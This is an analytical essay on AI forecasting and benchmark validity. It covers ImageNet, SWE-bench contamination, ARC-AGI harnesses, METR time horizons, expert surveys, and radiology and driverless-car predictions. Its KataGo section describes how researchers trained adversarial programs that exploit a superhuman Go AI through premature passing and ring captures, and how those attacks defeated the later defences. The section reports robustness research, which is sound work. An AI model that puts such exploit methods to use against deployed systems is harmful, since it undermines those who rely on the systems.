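The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's poll, thought AI researchers had kept making the same mistake since the 1950s. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he called it the first step fallacy. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* summarises it as treating an initial success as a promise, perhaps even a guarantee, of far greater ones. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Measurements of the monkey's height above the ground would show steady improvement, but only until it reached the top of the tree.

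In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus's doubt that a computer-controlled arm could move fast enough to play table tennis, which was an easier target than the first-step objection. Robots have since played table tennis against people. But the first-step objection doesn't depend on Dreyfus's record as a forecaster. A method can improve for years and still be the wrong one, so it doesn't follow from a method's progress that it is the right one.

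The objection can't show that a particular method is the wrong one, though. To judge that, a forecaster has to check whether later successes needed a different method. Deep Blue's methods were of little use outside chess, whereas residual networks and next-word prediction were later used for many other tasks. Such wide use is better evidence for a method than a rising score on one task, but it can't rule out that the method will reach a limit later. Open-ended research, where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test failed, may be one such limit.

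Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) and *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) that people infer wider competence from a machine's performance on one task because that inference works for people. Someone who can tell you that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer the other questions.

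*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that a person who plays chess well must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for other things, since nobody is born knowing how to play. A chess program may have no such abilities, because its programmers worked out how to play and built that into the program.

Brooks's example is out of date, because current language models that can write the caption also answer the Frisbee questions easily. His underlying warning still applies, as Gemini's weak chess showed, whereas a person who won gold at a mathematical olympiad could probably become a decent player with some practice. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted Brooks as still holding that AI was not about to replace programmers, drivers or scientists.

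### Whether a score measures the ability

In psychology, a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability people think it measures. A reading test has little construct validity if candidates can answer the questions without reading the passage. Benchmarks for intelligence are especially hard to validate because, as Brooks noted, "intelligence" is what Marvin Minsky called a suitcase word, into which people pack many meanings.

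Neural networks often pass such tests by shortcut learning. Training rewards any pattern that reduces the error. If nearly every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, a network can do well by labelling any mostly green picture with a brown patch "cow". The test photographs usually come from the same collection, so the shortcut works on them too, and the developer discovers the problem only when the network is given a different kind of picture, such as a cow on a beach. The Breakout network whose score collapsed when researchers moved the paddle had probably learned a similar shortcut.

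In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked scores on ImageNet, one of the field's best-known benchmarks, by rebuilding its test set. They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded in a similar period, and had crowd workers label them under the original instructions. Then they ran dozens of existing classifiers on the new test set.

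Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. With one guess per photograph, the best network's accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%. With five guesses, the best network's error rose from about 4% to about 10%, which cancelled roughly five years of progress.

One explanation is that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test. They had used the same photographs for years and kept whichever designs scored best, so some of the gains might have been luck on those particular pictures. In that case the newest networks, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the results fitted a straight line:

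new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a 1.1-point gain on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder to classify. They could almost restore the old scores by using only the easiest pictures they had collected.

The order of the models and the gaps between them held up on the new photographs, which supports using ImageNet to judge the speed of progress. The result weakens the comparison with people, though. In 2015 the best network beat the trained annotator by about 1.5 points, but a small change in how the photographs were chosen raised the networks' error by four times as much. The increase shows that "human level" depended on details that had seemed unimportant. It doesn't show that the networks were behind people, who might find the new photographs harder too.

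The new test would also have missed some shortcuts. Cows in Flickr photographs still mostly stand on grass, so a network that relied on the grass to identify them would have done well on both sets. Recht and colleagues showed that the gains carried over to new photographs from the same source, but not that the networks recognise objects as people do.

### Superhuman on average, beatable by a trick

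Go programs beat every professional in ordinary play, so their strength is not in similar doubt. KataGo, the strongest one that anyone can download, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

Their attacker played only against fixed copies of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to find out what it would play in any position, but it couldn't see the weights. The attacker first learned to get KataGo to pass too early and lose on a technicality of the scoring rules. The team blocked this with a simple rule, after which that attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then repeated the training against the patched program and got a much more damaging attacker, which lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it.

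The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play far better than any human. With 10 million positions, which takes a good home computer over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before its ring of stones was captured.

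The attacker is a poor player that loses to amateurs. This breaks the Elo scale's assumption that one number describes a player's strength against every opponent. Under the Elo formula, the attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo would place it about 620 points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat it would be rated higher still.

People can use the trick as well. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

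KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attack stopped working, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against the new version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Defence | Best results of newly trained attackers |
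|---|---|
| More practice from ring positions | 91% wins with a new trick at 512 positions per move; 56% with a ring at 65,536, against a later version |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% wins at 512 positions per move, 42% for another attacker at 65,536 |
| A transformer in place of the convolutional network | Ring attacks still worked |

The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the program it beat. A novice can learn to deal with the ring from a short explanation, but KataGo saw a great many examples and each time learned to handle little more than the versions it had practised. That counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion that AlphaGo's methods were touching the foundations of human intelligence, at least if those foundations include picking up a concept like "ring" and applying it everywhere.

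KataGo is still superhuman. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with it for years without finding the flaw, and the strongest attack came from a dedicated search that used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Attacks became harder when KataGo searched more during play, and also when it received more defensive training. Whether the flaw matters to a timeline depends on the work being forecast. Average performance is a fair guide to how well a system will translate manuals, but a poor guide to how well it will guard a bank's computers, because attackers can profit from finding a single case it misjudges.

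### Leaked answers and broken questions

ImageNet remained a surprisingly reliable benchmark after years of use. Coding tests have become less reliable, mainly because language models train on the public web, which contains many of the answers.

SWE-bench tests models on real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the code. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. In 2024 OpenAI paid software engineers to check the problems and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of AI progress in programming.

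In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features nobody had requested.

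About 82 of the 500 problems are bad. If none of them can be solved without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so progress may have appeared to slow because few fair problems were left to solve.

Models had information about the benchmark that the problems did not supply. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning cited the release notes for a later version of the software, which named the setting that the hidden test required. OpenAI then used another model to prompt three leading models about the problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

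OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After an audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had independently reached a similar conclusion, with 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. On OpenAI's estimate, a model that solved all the sound tasks and only those would score about 70%, so at least 10 points of the record must have come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied the fixes from the projects' histories.

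OpenAI competes on these rankings, and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that leaked answers can inflate the scores of OpenAI's rivals, especially makers of open models. But OpenAI showed that its own model used leaked answers too, and published examples that anyone can check.

The audits show how quickly a benchmark can lose its value once every developer wants a good score on it. Overly strict tests make scores too low and leaked answers make them too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger. A forecaster who extrapolates from such scores may be projecting these errors into the future. The audits don't show that models had stopped improving at programming.

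### Skill, and how quickly a system acquires it

Chollet argued that even a clean test of skill would not measure intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill at a task by adding enough training data or built-in knowledge, without making the system better at learning. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old. If one student prepares for ten hours and another for a thousand, and both get the same exam mark, the first learns faster. AlphaZero rates lower on this measure because it trained on 21 million games.

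His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of small puzzles with coloured grids. A solver might see three pairs of grids in which every closed outline in the first grid is filled with yellow in the second. The solver then has to draw the second grid of a new pair. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should be of no use. The rules use only ideas that Chollet took to be close to innate in people, such as objects and counting.

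The best models did poorly on the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, for several years. A harder second version followed in 2025, and the best entry in that year's contest scored 24% on it under tight cost limits. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Accuracy alone doesn't measure efficiency, which Chollet cared about. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of attempts at these puzzles, found that some systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

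ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, built efficiency into the score. It consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the buttons do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human's actions / machine's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A machine that needs 40 actions where the human needed 20 gets 25%. At launch, the human in the formula was the second-best of ten first-time players, a fairly demanding standard. People had solved every game, and every leading model scored below 1%.

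### One model, two scores

Within six months the record had risen to 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connected the model to the game. The semi-private games in the table are those that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, does not publish.

| Model | Reported | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.37% |
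| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The difference is mostly due to memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and short notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two features of its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long history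 instead of cutting it off. The score then nearly tripled, and the model used a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize later built a harness of this kind, the Provider Adapter, and tested GPT-6 Astra with both it and the standard harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, well above its best result in the standard harness at full effort.

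Only the standard harness treats all companies' models alike, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with Opus 5's 30.2%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* complained that a widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness, and admitted that TNW had printed it too. But the adapter seems the fairer test of how well a system can learn an unfamiliar game, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

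Letting developers choose the harness is risky. At launch, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness people had built for that game, and 0% on a game the harness was not built for. The high score reflected the programmers' understanding of the game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rejected harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers state them. By that rule, Astra's higher score is legitimate.

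### Whether ARC escaped the problem it was built to solve

A critic could point out that ARC has twice had to change what counts as success. People who work in AI have long complained that whenever a machine manages something, someone says it wasn't real thinking. Chollet answered this complaint in 2019, writing that no single skill can demonstrate intelligence unless it is the skill of learning a broad range of new tasks. ARC was meant to test that skill, so it is harder for him than for most critics to dismiss a high score.

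Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that machines might eventually solve the games but need far more trial and error than people. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished them, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone and said that Astra had met the standard, but declined to call it AGI because the games, unlike most of life, are small and deterministic and have fixed goals.

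The ARC-AGI-3 scoring formula counts the actions a model takes inside a game, but Chollet's definition of intelligence also considers how much relevant practice the system had beforehand. After March 2026, every developer knew what the games were like and could have trained models on thousands of similar ones. High scores could then reflect that practice rather than an ability to learn unfamiliar games efficiently. The Decoder raised this possibility for Opus 5, whose gains Anthropic had not explained. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games, but they don't show whether Anthropic did this. Nobody has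 published such a comparison for Astra.

The other doubt is about the puzzles themselves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a measure tied so closely to one class of puzzle may capture only an aptitude for those puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the original grids to test whether a model that finds a rule can also apply it in closely related exercises, as a person who understood the rule could.

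The test resisted memorised answers, unlike SWE-bench, but people still read too much into the results in both directions. Many people took the scores below 1% in March 2026 as proof that models could not learn anything new. Those scores were low partly because of the harness, and the scoring formula also made the gap between models and humans look larger than it was. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games, which is what a player gets by taking 44% more actions than the standard on every level. Anyone who lengthened their timeline because of the March scores should shorten it again given the September scores.

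### Measuring in hours of work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a scale that relates more directly to jobs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. Models succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. The study fitted a curve to each model's results, which has the form

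chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply the chance falls. The model's time horizon, h, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours, so this benchmark has also reached its limit.

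A model with a one-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the horizon doesn't show that it can replace an hour of somebody's work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes, which puts β close to 1. If the curve kept that shape, 99% reliability would have required tasks of about 36 seconds. The tasks were also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and rarely required dealing with other people. The people whose times METR used often didn't know the software. In one comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a fault as the people who maintained the project, so a task that METR timed at an hour may take an expert employee only a few minutes.

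The trend is more reliable than the absolute level, as with ImageNet. Messier tasks shorten every model's time horizon, but they don't necessarily change how fast it doubles.

### What happened to output

METR also tested how AI affects real work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 programmers bring 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to save 24% of their time. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

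Those results are for tools that are now more than a year and a half old, used by people with years of experience on the code, who have the least to gain from help. In February 2026 METR reported that later data suggested AI now saved time, about 18% for returning programmers, though the margin of error still included no effect. The true saving was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI, which had made the experiment hard to run. The first study's gap between how much time programmers thought AI saved them and the measured effect still stands, so testimonials are poor evidence, even from experts about their own work.

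A larger study found that much of the gain did not reach users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes how Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured each stage of software production. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Some loss of this kind follows from arithmetic. If writing code takes 30% of the time needed to finish a product and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole job takes 73% as long and output rises by 37%. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review it and find customers. Downloads may also be flat because people only have time for so many programs, in which case better AI would not change the figure much.

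Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects, so small effects on output are direct evidence that it had not arrived. They are much weaker evidence of how far off HLMI is, because the surveys defined HLMI by what machines can do without help. A system that does 90% of a job instantly but leaves the rest to a person working at the old speed can raise output at most tenfold. That limit disappears once the system can do the rest too, and the earlier output figures would not have shown how close it was to doing so.

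## How expert forecasts and predicted milestones turned out

The averaged forecast in the 2016 survey was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, so it may take decades to find out whether it was right. The same forecast put the chance of HLMI by 2025 at 10%. In 2025, no machine could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but this is very little evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because the forecast implied a 90% chance of that outcome. Later surveys are a better check, and so are the tasks that respondents expected machines to master within ten years.

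### Four surveys, one question

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, with almost the same wording for HLMI. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The fourth survey collected answers in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026.

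| Answers collected | Venues sampled | Respondents | HLMI, 50% | Years away | All occupations, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was forecast to be 37 years away, compared with 45 years in the 2016 survey. Six years of that difference had passed between the surveys, so the expected date moved only two years earlier. The 2019 survey *Forecasting AI Progress* got a date of 2060, even though its definition of HLMI was easier to meet. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and GPT-3 all appeared between 2016 and 2022, but machine learning researchers as a group hardly changed their expected date for HLMI. Their forecast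 for the automation of all occupations moved 26 years later over the same period.

One reason may be that the 2061 figure already included any effect of the Lee Sedol match. Nobody can measure that effect, because no earlier survey used the same wording. Respondents had also expected a lot of progress, giving machines an even chance of managing 20 of 32 specific tasks within ten years, and a forecaster who expects fast progress has no reason to change her date when it happens. Or the dates may have been so loosely connected to evidence that new results didn't affect them, as Alexander's reading of the 2016 answers would suggest.

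The forecast date then moved 12 years earlier in 14 months. Between the second and third surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which let millions of people, including researchers in other branches of AI, try a general system for themselves. Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

Some of the 12-year shift may come from a change in the sample, since AI Impacts went from two publication venues to six in 2023. The 2023 and 2024 surveys are easier to compare because both used six venues, and the date still moved five years earlier between them.

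Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for specific tasks moved much less, coming forward by only about a year on average between 2022 and 2023. If researchers had mainly learned that particular abilities were closer than they had thought, these dates should have moved more. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about how much such abilities add up to, or about which dates sounded reasonable.

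The date by which forecasters gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved later, from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey. As the years passed without HLMI, the earliest dates were ruled out, while some of the probability in the far future shifted to earlier dates. Muehlhauser had complained that the typical forecast slipped by a year every year. The HLMI surveys don't show that pattern, since even the 10% date slipped by only two years in seven.

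The sample is also less reliable than it was, because the response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, was among those who refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. If researchers who share his view stay away, the forecast dates may be too early. According to Portfolio, the survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues, and that could make the dates too late. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023, but, as in 2016, such checks can't show whether the people who didn't respond hold different opinions.

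The 2016 date was 19 years later than the 2024 respondents' date. Those respondents may also be wrong, and their answers were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

### Tasks with a date

The 2016 respondents also estimated when machines would be able to do particular tasks, and many of those dates have passed. Grace and colleagues described each task in some detail but named no judge, so the developer or whoever ran a contest usually decides whether a machine has succeeded.

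| Task | Even chance by | What happened | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeek's model scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 paper; the best student got 90 | DeepSeek |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat the human baseline in all 57 standard games in 2020 | DeepMind |
| Write a history essay that would get high marks at school | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade in the Advanced Placement US history exam in 2023 | OpenAI |
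| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, outside the tournament | Its developers, in *Science* |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019, but not above the best | The game's official ranking |
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best humans | 2019 | People were still winning when the date passed | Organisers of the yearly contest |
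| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | A robot folded laundry in 2024, much more slowly than a person | Physical Intelligence, which built it |
| Run telephone banking as well as human staff | 2024 | An Australian bank reversed its plan to replace 45 staff in 2025 | The bank, after a union dispute |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Open | – |
| Beat the best Go players with a human's amount of practice | 2034 | Open | – |

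A missed date in this table doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong. If respondents were well calibrated, machines should have managed about half of the tasks by their dates. Respondents would have been too pessimistic if machines had managed nearly all of them early.

Machines reached milestones earlier than forecast, sometimes by decades, on tasks that take place entirely in text or in a simulator, but later than forecast on handling cloth and dealing with bank customers. Angry Birds is an exception because machines were late at it even though it runs on a screen, but the game tests whether a program can predict how blocks will fall.

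The Putnam forecast was the furthest off, by about 25 years. DeepSeek arranged the marking of its own model's answers, which gives sceptics some reason to doubt the result. The start-up Axiom avoided this problem by writing its solutions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It eventually solved all twelve problems of the December 2025 contest, though not all within the students' time limit. Both successes came soon after developers began using reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics.

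Respondents put mathematical research even later, in 2059. In November 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, which Anthropic then used Claude to cut to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, and mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. If the proof is sound, 2059 looks far too late, although the proof still wouldn't meet the survey's wording. The survey requires a machine to come up with publishable theorems itself and prove them routinely and autonomously, whereas Claude worked with a person on an existing problem.

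The 2034 forecast for Go was for a program that could beat the best players after training on only as many games as a top professional plays, perhaps 50,000 in Lee Sedol's case. AlphaGo Zero needed about 50 times that many to become superhuman. Without the limit on training games, the forecast would have been absurd, since it was made two months after the Lee Sedol match.

Respondents therefore thought AI was about 18 years away from learning Go with as little practice as a person, at a time when it could almost play as well as a person. They may still be right. Self-play games are so easy to generate that few developers have a reason to attempt the task, so the lack of a success is little evidence of how hard it is. EfficientZero's results on Atari suggest that AI can learn from much less practice when developers try to reduce it.

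### Benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check than forecasts about AI's ability to do a task, because everyone can agree on the score. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Karnofsky in 2016 and was by then a professor at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict what the best scores on four benchmarks would be a year later. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it.

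| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were badly wrong about mathematics, fairly close on video, and too optimistic about resistance to attack. KataGo later lost many games to such attacks. Adjusting every forecast to assume faster AI progress would have made the one about resistance to attack less accurate.

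The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger test. In 2022 it recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Three years later it compared their forecasts with the results. The table shows the probability each group had given that progress would be at least as fast as it was.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
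|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models produced all four outcomes, so they count as one or two large surprises. Had they been independent, the superforecasters' figures would give them a combined probability of about 1 in 32,000. The superforecasters did worse than the experts here, although they had a better record on other subjects. The same tournament's forecasts for carbon capture and green hydrogen were too optimistic, so the superforecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. One explanation is that superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, and the past rate of progress on these benchmarks was a poor guide.

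FRI has since run a monthly panel, and the error seems to have continued. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts could have corrected for this bias after several years of such results, so bad luck is a less convincing explanation.

However, better scores don't always lead to useful work, and people who forecast AI's effects on jobs and traffic tended to overestimate them.

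### Radiologists and self-driving cars

In November 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Radiology seemed an ideal case because its images were digital and plentiful, and because deep networks had just overtaken people at classifying photographs.

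Ten years later, the advice looks bad. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and radiology vacancies were also at or near a record. The Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton spoke. That year, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

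He has a reasonable case about the images. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast cancer screening found 29% more cancers and cut doctors' reading work by 44%. But general models did worse than specialists on harder and more varied cases. *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025) used 50 difficult scans, of which specialists diagnosed 83% and GPT-5 only 30%, though a newer model reached 51% within months.

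His mistake was mainly to treat one task as the whole occupation. One study found that radiologists spend about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also plan scans, talk to other doctors and supervise trainees. If AI took over all the interpretation, each scan would need 36% less of their time, and a 56% rise in the number of scans would be enough to keep them all busy. Demand for scans tends to rise when they become cheaper and faster. Even if AI scores better, hospitals still have to deal with regulators and insurers and settle who is liable for a missed tumour.

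In 2016 Ford promised a self-driving car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing fleets by 2021. Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides by then. Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised a million robotaxis within about a year. None of this happened by the dates given. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024.

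A self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is still dangerous, and the remaining 1% includes a huge variety of events. Failures in those events turn up without anyone searching for them, unlike KataGo's flaw.

Driverless cars arrived later and on a smaller scale than predicted. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was providing over 400,000 rides a week by early 2026. Its own peer-reviewed comparison found far fewer injuries per mile than with human drivers in the same cities. But its fleet had only about 2,500 cars in late 2025, compared with the 62,000 minivans that Fiat Chrysler announced in 2018.

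The researchers in the 2016 survey, who mostly had no customers or investors to impress, were more cautious than the car companies. They gave machines an even chance of being able to drive a truck as well and as cheaply as a person by 2027. Aurora began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, then put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. A truck driver's job involves much more than driving one motorway route, so 2027 may prove somewhat too early.

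Musk kept making such forecasts about AI in general. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes his prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That was wrong by any definition that covers physical work, and most experts surveyed since then still put human-level AI in the future.

### Two people who changed their minds

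Irpan, who wrote in 2018 that deep reinforcement learning didn't work yet, has published his timeline twice. He defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (2020) also gives the dates he would have chosen in 2015.

| Year of forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
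| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

In 2020 his main reasons were that unsupervised learning had gone better than he expected and that progress might depend more on larger computers, and less on new ideas, than he had assumed. By 2024 language models had kept improving for longer than he had thought likely. He moved his 10% date seven years earlier, which put it four years away, but did not change his median.

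Ajeya Cotra wrote Open Philanthropy's most detailed forecast in 2020. Like Carey, she compared the computing power available for training with estimates based on the brain. Her median for transformative AI was about 2050. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved that median to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. In 2016, Karnofsky had claimed only that the chance by 2036 was at least 10%.

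Cotra shortened her timeline partly because she reconsidered what AI would have to do to transform the economy. She decided that automating AI research would be enough, because the AI could then develop whatever else was missing. Much of that research is programming, where a system gets quick feedback on whether its work is correct, so it may need far less training than a system that has to learn from projects lasting months. She had also seen language models improve at programming as they got larger.

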